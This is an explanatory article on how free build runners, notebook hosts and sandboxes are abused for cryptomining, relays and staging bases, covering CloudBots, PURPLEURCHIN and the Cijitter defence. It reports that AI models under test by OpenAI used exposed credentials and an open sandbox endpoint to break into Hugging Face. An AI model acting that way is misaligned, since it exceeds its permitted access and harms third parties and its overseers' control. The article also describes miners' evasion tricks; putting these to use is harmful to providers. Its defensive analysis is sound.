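# Public compute services as bases for miners, intruders and AI agents

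## What public compute services offer and how they are abused

A public compute service runs code that strangers supply, either free or on trial, with or without an account. Programmers, students and researchers rely on these services. Since at least 2014, others have used them to mine cryptocurrency at the provider's expense, hide where attacks come from, and keep intrusion tools off their own computers. In July 2026, AI systems being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI systems worked from a code-running service that belonged to neither company.

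### Five kinds of service

A build runner is a short-lived machine that builds and tests a piece of software each time its code changes, a practice called continuous integration (CI). When a volunteer corrects one line of a calendar program, for example, the service starts a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer, one of many on the same hardware), compiles the program there, runs its tests, reports the result and shuts the machine down. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, makes its standard runners free for public code, and GitHub (2026) kept that exemption when it revised its prices in January. GitHub (2024) reported that open-source projects used more than 7 billion minutes of machine time in one year, or about 13,000 years.

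A notebook host runs documents that mix text and code. The best known is Google's Colab, where a student can open an exercise in a browser and run it on Google's hardware, sometimes with the graphics processors that AI work needs. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, each user's code runs in a private virtual machine, which Google deletes after it has been idle for a while. Free notebooks can run for at most 12 hours.

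A demo space lets anyone publish a small running application. Hugging Face's *Spaces* suggests using one as a portfolio or to show a project at a conference, and a nonprofit that teaches teenagers had its summer-camp pupils put simple chatbots on them. In July 2026 the nonprofit found that new free accounts could no longer do this, as it reported in the forum thread *Gradio SDK now marked as “Paid” when creating a new Space*. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, creating a Space that needs a processor now generally requires a paid plan, though a free personal account in good standing can still host two Spaces of one particular type.

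An online judge takes a program, runs it against tests and scores it. Someone practising for a programming contest submits a solution and learns a few seconds later which tests it failed. AI researchers use similar systems to grade code that language models write.

An online judge usually runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. Companies also rent sandboxes directly, and many now do so for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. Google says the agent built into Colab proposes a plan, runs code, examines the results, corrects errors and adjusts the plan, which is how agents generally work. If an office worker asks an agent to chart last quarter's sales, the agent writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox, where a mistake can do little damage to the worker's computer.

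Developers also use sandboxes for test runs, or evaluation runs, in which they give an agent a task and score the outcome. Some test runs measure dangerous skills. In the one that led to the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI (2026) asked its models to exploit software flaws, switched off the filters that stop its public products from doing such work, and limited the models' network access to installing software packages.

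Providers have both social and commercial reasons to offer free compute. GitHub presents its free runners as support for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Google says it wants to reach students and "under-resourced groups", and openly refers to "compute subsidies". Free users may also become paying ones, and Google lifts several of Colab's restrictions for anyone who buys a plan. Providers can afford this because most honest users want little compute, and because idle timeouts, short session lifetimes and the lack of guaranteed capacity keep the cost per person low. These limits control costs only if each person takes no more than one person's share.

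### What an abuser gains

The most obvious resource to steal is processor time. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods, also includes bandwidth, which attackers can sell to proxy networks. These networks let paying customers send traffic from another location.

A trusted network address is useful even if the machine behind it is weak. A company can hardly block a big cloud provider the way it could block an obscure server, because its own staff and customers use that provider for legitimate work. In *CloudBots*, the security consultants Ragan and Salazar (2014) built a network of machines from free trials and reported that web filters did not block it. The trials also gave them storage, which an intruder can use for tools and stolen files.

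Providers discard a build runner when its job ends and a notebook machine when its user stops using it. This saves money and gives the next user a clean start, but it also erases whatever an intruder left on the disk. Investigators then depend on logs, which can lack detail. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in a March security plan that organisations often have limited insight into what a compromised build job ran or where it sent data.

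In 2024 Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* forbade Colab users to host files, connect to remote proxies, mine cryptocurrency, crack passwords or run denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline). Users had probably tried these activities before Google banned them.

Of these uses, mining makes money most directly. In the cryptocurrencies that people mine, computers compete to confirm each new batch of transactions by guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the network pays the winner in new coins. A machine's chance of winning equals its share of all the guesses. One small machine might take years to win, so miners join pools, which combine their guesses and divide the reward in proportion to each miner's work. Almost any processor can therefore earn something in an hour. On an ordinary rented machine, those earnings are usually less than the rent, so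 people paying for the machine have no financial reason to mine.

A miner using a free account pays nothing for computing, so any income is profit. Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining* calls mining at someone else's expense "a license to print money", but notes that each machine earns little and that criminals need many of them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls mining on free or time-limited cloud resources freejacking. Build services suit freejackers particularly well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Robbery on DevOps* that these services offer plenty of computing with loose protection, and that mining jobs don't stand out because honest builds also work a processor hard.

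### Isolation and outbound access

All of these services need isolation, which protects the host and its other customers from each customer's code. *Networking and security*, from the cloud computing company Modal, describes two kinds. In one, a program called gVisor handles the requests that the customer's code would otherwise make to the host's operating system. In the other, the code runs in a virtual machine with its own operating system, and the processor's hardware enforces the separation.

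Neither version protects computers elsewhere on the internet. Code inside a perfectly sealed machine can still attack a hospital's server if the provider lets it open a connection to that server. The provider has to control this outbound access, also called egress, separately. Tuttle (2026) writes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that "isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences." The article is partly an advertisement, since Tuttle wrote it for Vercel, a web-hosting company that offers a sandbox with a network firewall. But the argument is right, and other companies' documentation supports it.

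Modal's sandboxes can connect to any public address by default, although customers can restrict or block that access. E2B's *Internet access* describes the same default for E2B's sandboxes. GitHub wrote in March 2026 that its hosted runners allowed unrestricted outbound connections, and it planned to preview a firewall six to nine months later. The firewall would sit outside the runner's virtual machine, so that an intruder with full control of the machine could not change it. Hugging Face limits demo spaces to three ports (numbered channels for network traffic), two of which are the standard web ports. This blocks many other kinds of connection but leaves most websites reachable.

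OpenAI chose the opposite default for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run with full internet access, but the connection is turned off before the agent starts unless the user chooses otherwise. OpenAI's main concern is prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or file tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions, such as sending private code to an outside server. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) likewise describes limiting an agent's access to both files and the network.

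These measures mostly protect the customer's own secrets and protect strangers only as a side effect. Providers' incentives probably explain much about the defaults. A provider with weak isolation loses its own machines and its customers' trust, but when it leaves outbound access open, part of the harm falls on people who have no contract with it.

A provider also cannot cut every connection, because builds download the libraries they depend on, and agents fetch code, query databases and upload results. Tuttle recommends granting only the connections a job needs and withdrawing each one as soon as the job stops needing it. For example, a job might install its packages first and lose access to the package service before any untrusted code runs. This requires someone to list the permitted connections for every job. A permitted destination may also be able to forward traffic elsewhere, so a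 short list reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### Relay, staging base and command channel

Suppose an intruder wants to steal a mail-order firm's customer files without being identified. The intruder connects through a machine at a free notebook host, which acts as a relay by passing traffic on, so the firm's logs show the notebook host's address instead of the intruder's. The intruder keeps tools, and later the copied files, in an account at another service, which serves as the staging base. Once the intruder controls a computer inside the firm, a command channel carries instructions to it and results back. This channel can also run through a public service, so that the firm's computer appears to be visiting a site that many of the staff already use.

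When the firm's security team finds the strange address, it complains to the notebook host, which may have already deleted the machine.

A single machine can fill all three roles. Hugging Face called the outside sandbox in the July intrusion a "control, staging, and egress base", in an account reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

To the provider, such uses look quite different from mining. A miner takes all the processor time it can get and sends out very little data. A relay may barely load the processor, so a provider that looks only for overworked machines may not notice it.

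### Three ways in

An abuser must first get code running on the service. Criminals use several routes at the same time. Lemos (2022), in *Cybercriminals Fighting Over Cloud Workloads for Cryptomining*, described compromised cloud accounts, misconfigured machines and abused trial accounts as sources of computing power. Who is harmed depends a good deal on the route.

The simplest way to abuse these services is to open a free account. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* described in 2021 how gangs signed up, mined until the free allowance ran out, and signed up again. This takes up the provider's hardware and staff time, and it slows the service for other users. Sourcehut, a small code host, complained of long build queues, and paying customers also saw their service slow down. When abuse leads a provider to withdraw its free offer, lone developers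 lose the most. The harm from mining is largely limited to the provider and its users, but when a free account is used as a relay, there is also a victim at the far end of the connection.

An abuser can instead take over someone else's account. People leave passwords, keys and access tokens where anyone can find and use them. In its review of the July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services. The models used one account as an outbound relay and staging path, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. The first person at risk is the account's owner, who may get the bill or lose private data, and who looks like the culprit to anyone who traces the traffic. To the provider, the abuser looks like a known customer with a valid credential.

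Build runners hold credentials, which they need to publish the software they build, so an intruder who gets into a runner may also gain access to other accounts. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows, the scripts that tell a runner what to do. They found that 99.8% had permission to change the project's code as well as read it, which they counted as excessive.

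Abusers don't need a credential when a customer of a compute service builds an application on it and leaves an open endpoint, an address that accepts requests from anyone without a login. The models got their outside sandbox this way in July 2026. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, a customer's application compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet, much as an online judge does, without requiring authentication. Modal stressed that its isolation had held and that no other customer's work was affected. But the agent didn't need to break the isolation, because the application already gave it a working machine with internet access, at the customer's expense. The agent went on to attack Hugging Face, which had no say in how the customer had set up the endpoint.

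## Cryptomining on free build services, 2014–2021

People have mined cryptocurrency on free build runners since at least 2014. In the most detailed count, Li and colleagues found 1,974 instances from 2014 to 2021. They also built Cijitter, a defence that slows miners down instead of trying to catch them.

For a time, miners had an easier source of stolen processor time in other people's web browsers. A mining script placed in a web page ran on each visitor's computer for as long as the page stayed open. This would have been hopeless with Bitcoin, because ordinary processors cannot compete with chips built only to mine it. But *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) describes a newer group of currencies, including Monero, whose puzzles need a lot of memory. This reduces the advantage of specialized chips, so an ordinary computer can earn something.

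Browser mining then collapsed. Liu, Li and colleagues, a separate team led from Tsinghua University, estimated that more than 50 million browsers were mining in March 2018 and about 100,000 some years later. Mining farms with special hardware had outcompeted the browsers. Monero changed its puzzle to hold the farms back, but the new puzzle was designed for general-purpose processors and ran badly inside a browser. A build runer has a general-purpose processor and can run the puzzle without a browser. Li and colleagues see free build services as the replacement for browser mining. This fits the growth of the abuse in later years, but not its start in 2014.

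### Why a mining job looks like a build

A build runner carries out whatever instructions a project contains. To mine on one, a person creates a repository (a project's collection of files on a site such as GitHub), adds build instructions that start a mining program, and submits a change. The build service then starts a machine and runs the miner, just as it would compile the calendar program. When the job ends, the service sends a notice of the result, which triggers the next job in the scheme that Li and colleagues describe. They report mining jobs that lasted up to 33 months, probably by counting such a loop as one job, since services cut off individual builds long before that.

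MITRE lists the usual signs of mining, chiefly programs that load the processor heavily for a long time and connections to known mining pools. Heavy processor use all night is suspicious on an office computer, but on a build runner it may come from a legitimate job, such as compiling a web browser.

Miners also try to blend in. *Cryptocurrency is a disaster* (DeVault, 2021) lists tricks used at Sourcehut, which DeVault founded, and at other hosts. Some miners limited their processor use to mislead monitoring tools. Others added mining software to the build systems of real free-software projects, so that the jobs appeared to belong to a project with a history and honest contributors. Aqua Security's *Container Security Alert* describes a campaign in which 11 GitHub users created 51 projects that posed as popular software, and used the automatic builds of several services to mine.

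### Finding miners by their wallets

A miner can rename the program and disguise the project, but must still give the program a pool to join and the address of the wallet that will receive the coins. The address is a long string of characters that works like an account number, so the miner doesn't get paid if it's missing or wrong.

Li and colleagues searched for these details in GitHub repositories and in the logs that build services keep of each job. Their scanner, CijScan, reads both the build instructions and the logs, according to *Ambush from All Sides* (2024), a later study of build script security. Searching for these details avoids having to judge whether a job uses the processor too heavily, because a legitimate build has no reason to connect to a mining pool.

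The search found 607 GitHub accounts with 865 repositories, which used 71 pools and 104 wallet addresses, or nearly six accounts per wallet. Aqua Security also studied an operator who ran several accounts with copies of the same repositories. Its researchers thought the operator wanted to draw less attention to each account and have spares when GitHub banned some. Using many accounts works against a provider that examines them one at a time, but sorting them by wallet reveals the connection because the operator wants all the money in one place. Li and colleagues traced 30 campaigns in 12 currencies. Monero was the most popular and brought in the most money.

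They give two figures for the number of build services affected: 11 "mainstream" platforms in their abstract and 23 "victimized" ones in a diagram on their conference poster. The poster doesn't explain the difference. The word "mainstream" suggests that the 11 are the bigger names among the 23. The larger figure might also come from a looser test, such as counting every service for which a repository held build instructions, even if no mining took place there. Either way, the problem was widespread. The Record named ten abused services in 2021, most of them build services.

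The true number of instances was probably higher than 1,974, because this method finds only miners who left a wallet or pool address in a readable place. A miner could instead have the build fetch the address from an outside web page. Scanning can also flag innocent projects, because cryptocurrency developers have legitimate reasons to put wallet addresses in their tests.

Even when the mining is real, the project may not be to blame. In *GitHub Banned All CI for Our (OSS) Org*, a developer posting as BlueMatt reported that GitHub had shut off all build runners for an open-source project. After weeks of enquiries, the developer learned that the apparent cause was mining by outside contributors. The post gives only one side of a dispute, but it fits DeVault's description of miners who hide in other people's builds.

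### What the mining paid

LayerCI, a small build service that miners had targeted, published two cases in 2021. Its *Crypto miners are killing free CI* begins with a GitHub user who made 717 changes to a single repository in one month, or about one an hour. The repository's name suggested a beginner's web project, but it contained scripts for mining WebDollar, a minor cryptocurrency.

The user's scheduled job on GitHub made a new change every hour, and each change set off builds at four other services, where all the mining took place. LayerCI estimated the income at $77 a month, using WebDollar's peak price that April of $0.0005 a coin. This implies about 154,000 coins a month, or 215 for each hourly round. Each round was therefore worth at most about 11 cents across the four services.

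The other user mined Monero through web browsers, years after the boom in browser mining had ended. Developers often have a build runner open a browser without a display to check that a website works. This user's build opened a page containing a miner in the same way and kept it open for most of an hour. LayerCI said the method was appealing because build services can recognise a mining program fairly easily, whereas automated browsers are common. A scan of the build instructions alone would also miss the miner, because the miner is on the page and the instructions need only include the page's address.

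Each browser earned about $2.50 a month. Sixty running at once would earn $150 a month, which LayerCI compared to the pay from a full-time job in Vietnam, where the user appeared to live. LayerCI didn't report that the user actually had 60 running, so the $150 is only what someone could earn this way.

Li and colleagues put the revenue from mining on build services at more than $20,000 a month, an average of about $670 for each of the 30 campaigns, or $190 for each of the 104 wallets. The averages are crude because the campaigns didn't all run at the same time and some surely earned far more than others. Still, they are of the same order as LayerCI's examples, and most of these miners were making pocket money or a modest wage.

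The victims lost much more than the miners gained. DeVault wrote that engineers at build services and other hosts had together spent thousands of hours on the problem. At $50 an hour, 2,000 hours would cost $100,000, or five months of the revenue that Li and colleagues estimated for all the miners together.

Mining also took place on other kinds of shared machines. *Crypto-Hotwire* (Coutinho, Pires and colleagues, 2020) reported 144 alerts about mining on the computers of a university in Rio de Janeiro in January and February 2018. The alerts probably came from about three machines, which set off about seven alerts a day. Anyone on campus could sit down at a computer, start a miner and leave.

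The researchers repeated the mining in a laboratory. Three of the slowest machines together earned 0.27 Brazilian reais a day. Their electricity cost about 1.50 reais a day, more than five times their earnings, based on the researchers' power readings and the electricity price implied by their calculations. The paper gives a far higher cost, apparently because it treats watts as kilowatts. The university's network monitors detected the machines by the mining pools they contacted. Looking for heavy traffic would not have worked, because the machines sent and received less data than ordinary office computers.

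### Coin prices and the surge of 2020–2021

LayerCI blamed the surge in abuse on rising cryptocurrency prices. By its figures, the total market value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. Over the same period, the large build services GitLab and then Travis CI restricted their free plans. In April 2021, DeVault described a "massive outbreak" of mining over the preceding months that had affected everyone who offered free processor time.

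Mining on free machines still takes time, because miners have to open accounts and replace the ones that providers close. A higher Monero price makes that work more worthwhile. If Monero had been worth a tenth as much, 60 browsers would have earned $15 a month, and hardly anyone would have bothered.

But a machine's mining income would not have risen tenfold along with the market. LayerCI's total includes currencies that nobody mines. A higher price also attracts more miners, who compete for the same number of new coins, so each machine's income grows less than the price. And GitLab announced its restrictions in September 2020, seven months before the market reached the level that LayerCI quotes. Higher prices probably explain how bad the abuse became in early 2021, but not why it existed, since Li and colleagues had found it in 2014.

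LayerCI concluded that free build services could survive in the long run only if cryptocurrencies gave up mining, and it was hopeful because Ethereum, the second-largest currency, planned to do so. Ethereum made the change in September 2022, but this helped build services little, because Ethereum's miners had mostly used graphics processors, which ordinary build runners lack, and Monero could still be mined. In July 2023, well after coin prices had fallen from their 2021 peak, Cirrus Labs' *Limiting free usage of Cirrus CI* (2023) still listed active miners among the reasons for cutting back its free build service. The web host Netlify's *Threat intelligence brief* used wallet addresses to trace one mining campaign back to July 2021. The campaign was more active in 2023 and 2024.

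### How Cijitter slows miners

If a provider cannot reliably tell miners from builders, banning suspects will hurt honest users. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that a builder would hardly notice and a miner could not afford. Cijitter works in four steps:

1. It watches how each job uses the machine's memory, and looks for access that is both very frequent and steady. A Monero miner reads from memory constantly, because the puzzle forces it to. Many builds use memory in bursts, with pauses while they download a file or write out a result.
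2. When it detects this pattern, it adds delays to the job.
3. The delays accumulate. A miner triggers them all the time and makes far fewer guesses per minute, while a typical build triggers few.
4. The miner's income falls until the work is no longer worth doing.

Li and colleagues also rely on the fact that mining is time-sensitive. A pool gives its members a puzzle based on the latest batch of transactions. When anyone in the world solves that batch, which happens about every two minutes for Monero, the puzzle expires and the pool sends out a new one. An answer to the old puzzle earns nothing, whereas an ordinary build is still useful if it finishes two minutes late.

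This deadline probably matters less than it seems. Each guess in mining is independent, so a miner who has to switch to a new puzzle loses only the guess in progress. A miner running at half speed makes half as many guesses and earns about half as much, with or without a deadline. The deadline adds to the loss only if the delays are long enough to make finished answers arrive too late. Most of Cijitter's effect likely comes from the memory test, which directs the delays at miners.

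The memory test is hard for miners to get around. Ordinary processors can compete in mining Monero because it requires heavy memory use. A miner who switched to a currency that needs little memory would have to compete with specialized chips. One who slowed the program down to look more like a build would avoid the delays but earn less, which is also what the provider wanted.

#### What the tests showed

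Li and colleagues tested Cijitter on benchmarks (standard programs for measuring a computer's speed) and on common build jobs. For miners, they report an average "delay ratio" of 95.3%, with a range of 93.1% to 97.3%. The poster does not define the ratio. If it means that miners lost 95.3% of their output, LayerCI's $77-a-month repository would have earned less than $4 a month. If it means that the same mining took 95.3% longer, output would have fallen by only about half, and the repository would still have earned about $39 a month.

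The much larger loss fits better with Li and colleagues' conclusion that Cijitter makes mining unprofitable. Someone who pays nothing for the machines would still profit from half the usual income, or even a twentieth of it, so "unprofitable" has to mean that the money is no longer worth the miner's time.

Cijitter slowed 94.3% of honest users' build jobs by less than 10%, so a 20-minute build would finish in under 22 minutes. The other 5.7% slowed more, probably because they used memory much as a miner does, for instance to run long scientific calculations. Developers with such jobs would face these longer delays on every build.

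Even so, mistakenly slowing a project does less harm than mistakenly banning it. A project that Cijitter mistook for a miner would have waited a little longer for its test results, while BlueMatt's project lost its runners for weeks.

A miner delayed by Cijitter still occupies a machine, a weakness that the speed tests could not measure. Aqua Security warned that when miners fill all the runners, honest builds have to wait. Cijitter shortens that queue only if miners leave, and they could open more accounts instead. If each browser in LayerCI's example lost 95.3% of its output, it would earn about 12 cents a month, and the user would need nearly 1,300 of them to make $150. That would be too many to manage by hand, but someone who could automate sign-up might still find it worthwhile.

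### Why the defence would not stop other abuse

Li and colleagues designed Cijitter to counter miners and tested it only against them. The way it works gives little reason to think it would do much against a relay, a staging base or a command channel.

A relay may use so little memory and processor time that Cijitter would not penalise it. Even if the provider slowed the relay so that forwarding each message took 20 milliseconds instead of one, someone using it to browse a stolen customer database would barely notice. The stolen data would also keep its value, since it does not expire every two minutes.

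Delays would affect a staging base even less, because stored files need no processor time until someone fetches them. Delays would slow an intruder who used the runner to crack passwords, which takes heavy computing, but how much would depend on the cracking program's memory use. The intruder would also have no deadline except the owner changing the password.

Some abusers make money from the network connection itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *LABRAT Stealthy Cryptojacking and Proxyjacking Campaign Targeting GitLab* describes attackers who mined on compromised machines and rented out the machines' network addresses. The owner of a machine loses bandwidth, and also reputation if someone renting the address uses it for an attack. Cijitter might eliminate such an operation's mining income without affecting its rental income.

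Searching for wallets and pools would not work well against intruders either. Miners depend on a limited number of pools, 71 in the data Li and colleagues collected, so a provider can keep a list of them up to date. An intruder can direct a relay at any computer on the internet, and the relay needs no wallet address because nobody is paying for its work.

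## Networks of free accounts: CloudBots and PURPLEURCHIN

Freejackers need many accounts. In 2014 Ragan and Salazar showed with CloudBots that software could open them. By November 2022 the operator of a criminal mining campaign called PURPLEURCHIN was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute, and had opened more than 130,000 at GitHub and other services.

### The CloudBots demonstration

Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar, who worked for the security consultancy Bishop Fox, got the idea from repeated email offers of a free Amazon machine, free storage or free code hosting, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Create Legal Botnet Abusing Free Cloud Service Offers* (2014). They had automated sign-ups once before, when they tested a sweepstakes website and showed that an attacker could improve the odds of winning by entering under many email addresses.

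A botnet is a network of machines that one person controls, usually home computers infected with malicious software. Ragan and Salazar wanted to find out whether they could build one from free cloud services, whether more such botnets would appear, and whether weak protection against automated sign-up should rank among the ten worst vulnerabilities.

They tested the sign-up process at more than 150 services. About two-thirds required new users only to confirm an email address. The rest required more, such as a credit card, a phone number or the answer to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

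Reports differ on how many of these services the pair then used. A July 2014 *Wired* story, which the security blog Darknet quotes at length, says they picked about 15 of the easy ones and built a network of around a thousand machines on them. Peters (2014), in *CloudBot*, describes 1,000 accounts across roughly 150 services. The *Wired* version is more likely, because it distinguishes the services the pair tested from the ones they used. Dark Reading's earlier article also gives 150 as the number tested.

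Ragan and Salazar's software filled in the sign-up forms and answered the confirmation emails. They could then send instructions to the whole network from any machine in it, so there was no single control server to shut down. When they first switched the system on, they realised they had written a start command but no stop command, and had to write one in the middle of the night.

In one of their first experiments, Ragan and Salazar mined Litecoin, a currency that suited ordinary processors better than Bitcoin did. Each account earned about 25 cents a day, so a thousand accounts would have earned about $250 a day. They stopped after a few hours because they didn't want to take so much electricity and processing power from the services. They left a few miners running for two weeks as a test, and none of the services detected them.

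The pair also flooded test targets with traffic. The targets went offline too quickly for them to measure the attack, but they estimated that their network could send as much traffic as 20,000 home computers. By that estimate, each free account could send as much as about 20 home computers, because cloud machines have much faster connections.

Ragan and Salazar believed the network might even be legal. They had not broken into anyone's computer, though they admitted they had probably stretched some terms of service.

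Others had exploited free accounts before the pair did. Peters reports that some services had already disabled their free trials by the time the pair tried them, and that one blamed suspected criminal abuse. Cloudmark's *Black Hat 2014* (2014), a blog post by someone who heard the pair speak at that year's Black Hat security conference, also mentions a couple of services that had closed sign-up to keep miners out.

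Many of the exposed companies were start-ups that rented machines from Amazon and gave trial users free time on them. Amazon had tightened its own sign-up over the previous couple of years, and by 2014 it required a credit card, a text message and an email confirmation. An abuser could avoid these checks by using Amazon's machines through a start-up, which then had to pay Amazon's bill.

### Making sign-up cost more than it earns

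In eWeek's *How to Prevent Automated Cloud Fraud* (2014), Ragan said that determined abusers could get around email, CAPTCHA, phone and credit-card checks, and that the aim should be to make automated sign-up "cost more than it's worth".

Ragan and Salazar's mining results give a rough idea of how much that is. Cloudmark reported that criminals could buy a webmail account for five cents and a verified PayPal account for $50. At 25 cents a day, a miner would recover the price of the webmail account in about five hours and that of the PayPal account in 200 days, by which time most free trials would have ended.

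Cloudmark therefore suggested that services charge one dollar, through PayPal, to sign up. The dollar would deter few miners, since they would earn it back in four days. Most of the deterrence would come from needing a PayPal account, but less so if miners could use the same account at many services. A miner who used one at 15 services would recover its $50 cost in about two weeks.

Any fee or extra check also puts off honest customers, which is why many start-ups asked for so little. Ragan and Salazar proposed that a service add checks only when something unusual happens. If a service normally gets 100 registrations a day and suddenly gets 1,000 in ten minutes, it can demand more proof of identity until the surge passes. Patient new customers can still join. A small company could also let people sign in with an account from a large company, such as Facebook, and rely on the large company's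 identity checks.

Their slides also recommend looking for abuse after an account opens. A service could look for groups of accounts that all do the same thing straight after sign-up, forms completed faster than a person can type, or email addresses at newly registered domains. Honest users don't have to do anything extra, but the provider loses some computing time because an abuser may have started mining before the pattern shows.

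In *Building a Legal Botnet in the Cloud*, Schneier (2014) saw no reason the method could not scale far beyond 1,000 accounts. One reader replied that Litecoin mining had become so much less profitable in recent months that it might not be worth the effort. PURPLEURCHIN later showed both that the method could scale that far and that the mining might earn too little to justify the effort.

### How PURPLEURCHIN worked

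The first report of the campaign came from Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*. Morin worked for Sysdig, a cloud security company, which had noticed suspicious behaviour in a container on Docker Hub, a public library of containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. The operator had put more than 130 container images (the stored copies from which containers start) on Docker Hub, and had divided the work among several kinds of container:

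- A registration container opened accounts by operating a web browser as a person would.
- A mail container received the confirmation emails and passed on what the registration software needed.
- A control container kept the list of accounts and told each account's GitHub project when to start mining.
- The mining containers did the actual guessing. A single run of a GitHub build could start more than 30 of them.
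- A dashboard showed the operator which miners were running and how much money they had made.

Unit 42 calls the group behind the campaign Automated Libra and places it in South Africa. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, which Unit 42 published in January 2023, describes a later version of the system. Each set of build instructions contained 64 jobs, and each job used one of five configurations, selected at random. Other containers sold the coins automatically on several exchanges.

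Dividing the work this way helped the operator survive bans. If GitHub closed a batch of accounts, the registration container could open more while the miners at other services kept running. Sysdig saw GitHub projects that lasted only a day or two, but could not tell whether GitHub had removed them or the operator had deleted them after using up the free allowance.

GitHub had a CAPTCHA, a picture test, at sign-up, but the operator's software solved it automatically. Unit 42 did not measure how often the software succeeded, but its researchers judged the process very effective based on the number of accounts created. The software followed a fixed script and needed no AI agent, though agents have since opened accounts as well.

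Most of the miners connected to a machine that the operator controlled, rather than directly to a mining pool. This machine passed their work on to the pools and kept the record of which wallet to pay. The miners' instructions therefore contained neither a known pool nor a wallet address, so a search like Li and colleagues' would have missed them. The operator was less careful on another build service, Semaphore, where the instructions openly named a public pool and a wallet.

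The operator also used a less familiar mining program. People who mine on other people's machines usually run one popular Monero miner, which security tools recognise. PURPLEURCHIN's miner started from inside an ordinary JavaScript program, and Morin thought this helped it escape detection.

In an interview for TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials*, Morin said that one reason the campaign had grown unnoticed was that it did not take over anyone's account. As a result, no account owner had an unexpected bill to complain about.

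### Counting the accounts

Sysdig and Unit 42 published very different numbers, and some later articles added mistakes. HKCERT's *Massive cryptomining campaign abuses free tier cloud dev resources* gives ten times as many GitHub accounts as Morin does. In the table, Heroku is an application host and Buddy is a build service.

| Source | GitHub | Heroku | Buddy | All services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
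| Morin | more than 30 | 2,000 | 900 | about 2,930 (sum) |
| HKCERT | 300 | 2,000 | 900 | 3,200 (sum) |
| Unit 42 | about 22,400 in three months | 100,723 | no figure | more than 130,000 |

Sysdig's count of GitHub accounts was almost certainly 30, not 300. Morin's report ends with a 42-entry list of GitHub usernames, and TechTarget printed "more than 30" after interviewing Morin. Later totals still included the figure of 300. Vumetric's *Hackers use CAPTCHA bypass to make 20K GitHub accounts in a month* (2023) credits Sysdig with finding 3,200 accounts, a total that is correct only if 300 of them were at GitHub.

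Unit 42's much larger numbers are compatible with Sysdig's. Sysdig counted the accounts it had come across by October 2022. Unit 42 analysed access logs and more than 250 gigabytes of data from the operator's own containers, so it could count accounts created over a much longer period. It also published after the busiest month.

The Hacker News' *Freejacking Campaign* (2023) gives the monthly numbers of new GitHub accounts from Unit 42's chart: three in September 2022, 1,652 in October and 20,725 in November. Nearly all the growth came after Morin's report was published on 25 October, so the publicity did not stop the operator.

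At three to five accounts a minute, the software could have opened all of November's accounts in three to five days, so it must have been idle or running well below its top speed for most of the month. Unit 42 warns that its chart is incomplete and that the same software may not have created every account.

About 123,000 of the 130,000 accounts were on GitHub or Heroku, and the rest were on other services, including the web host Togglebox. Unit 42 traced the operator's activity back to August 2019, but most of the accounts are probably much newer, since its evidence of the operator using Heroku goes back only to November 2021. A press article quoted in upnorth's forum thread *Purpleurchin Cryptocurrency Miners Scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts* gives a total of 180,000, but that number does not appear in Unit 42's report.

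PURPLEURCHIN's three to five registrations a minute might have escaped one of Ragan and Salazar's defences, watching for surges in sign-ups, because GitHub is so large. The same rate would stand out at a service that normally gets 100 registrations a day, since it would match a day's total within about half an hour. Checking what new accounts do after sign-up looks more promising, because thousands of PURPLEURCHIN accounts each created a project and started mining from much the same template.

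### The price of one Monero

Morin estimated that it would cost a provider more than $100,000 for PURPLEURCHIN to mine a single Monero. One Monero was then worth about $146, according to the October press coverage that upnorth quotes. The estimate works as follows:

1. A free GitHub account came with 2,000 minutes of runner time a month, or about 33 hours.
2. Sysdig put the cost of one account at $15 a month, based on what GitHub charged paying customers. That works out at 0.75 cents a minute.
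3. The free machines were small, with two processor cores each. Sysdig estimated that a miner would need several thousand accounts to earn $137, which was probably the price of one Monero on the day of the calculation.
4. A customer who bought the same amount of computing on GitHub's cheapest Linux runner would pay about $103,000.

At $15 per account, $103,000 corresponds to nearly 6,900 accounts, each using its full allowance for one month. Together they would use about 26 years of machine time. Each account would earn the miner two cents, so the provider would give away about $750 of computing for every dollar the miner made.

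Sysdig had made a similar estimate for mining on cloud machines that belonged to other people. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, Lang (2022) traced about 40 Monero, worth some $8,100, to TeamTNT, a criminal group that mined this way. Lang estimated that the victims' cloud bills came to $430,000, or about $11,000 for each Monero and $53 for each dollar the group gained.

PURPLEURCHIN thus looks nine times as wasteful per coin. The difference likely comes from the price of runner time, since a build service charges for managing the machines as well as for the machines themselves. The small size of GitHub's free machines explains why a miner needs so many accounts, but not the higher cost per coin. Lang found that a coin costs about the same to mine on a larger machine, which mines faster but costs proportionally more to rent.

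The two ratios also measure different losses. TeamTNT's victims were customers who owed the cloud company the full price, while GitHub lost only the electricity, the wear on its hardware, and any sales it missed because miners had filled its machines. If those losses came to a tenth of the $103,000 list price, one Monero would have cost GitHub about $10,000, and the ratio would be about 75 to one, not far from TeamTNT's.

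The estimate may be too low in other ways. It is based on a limit of 2,000 free minutes per account, but GitHub's exemption for public projects could have let an account use more.

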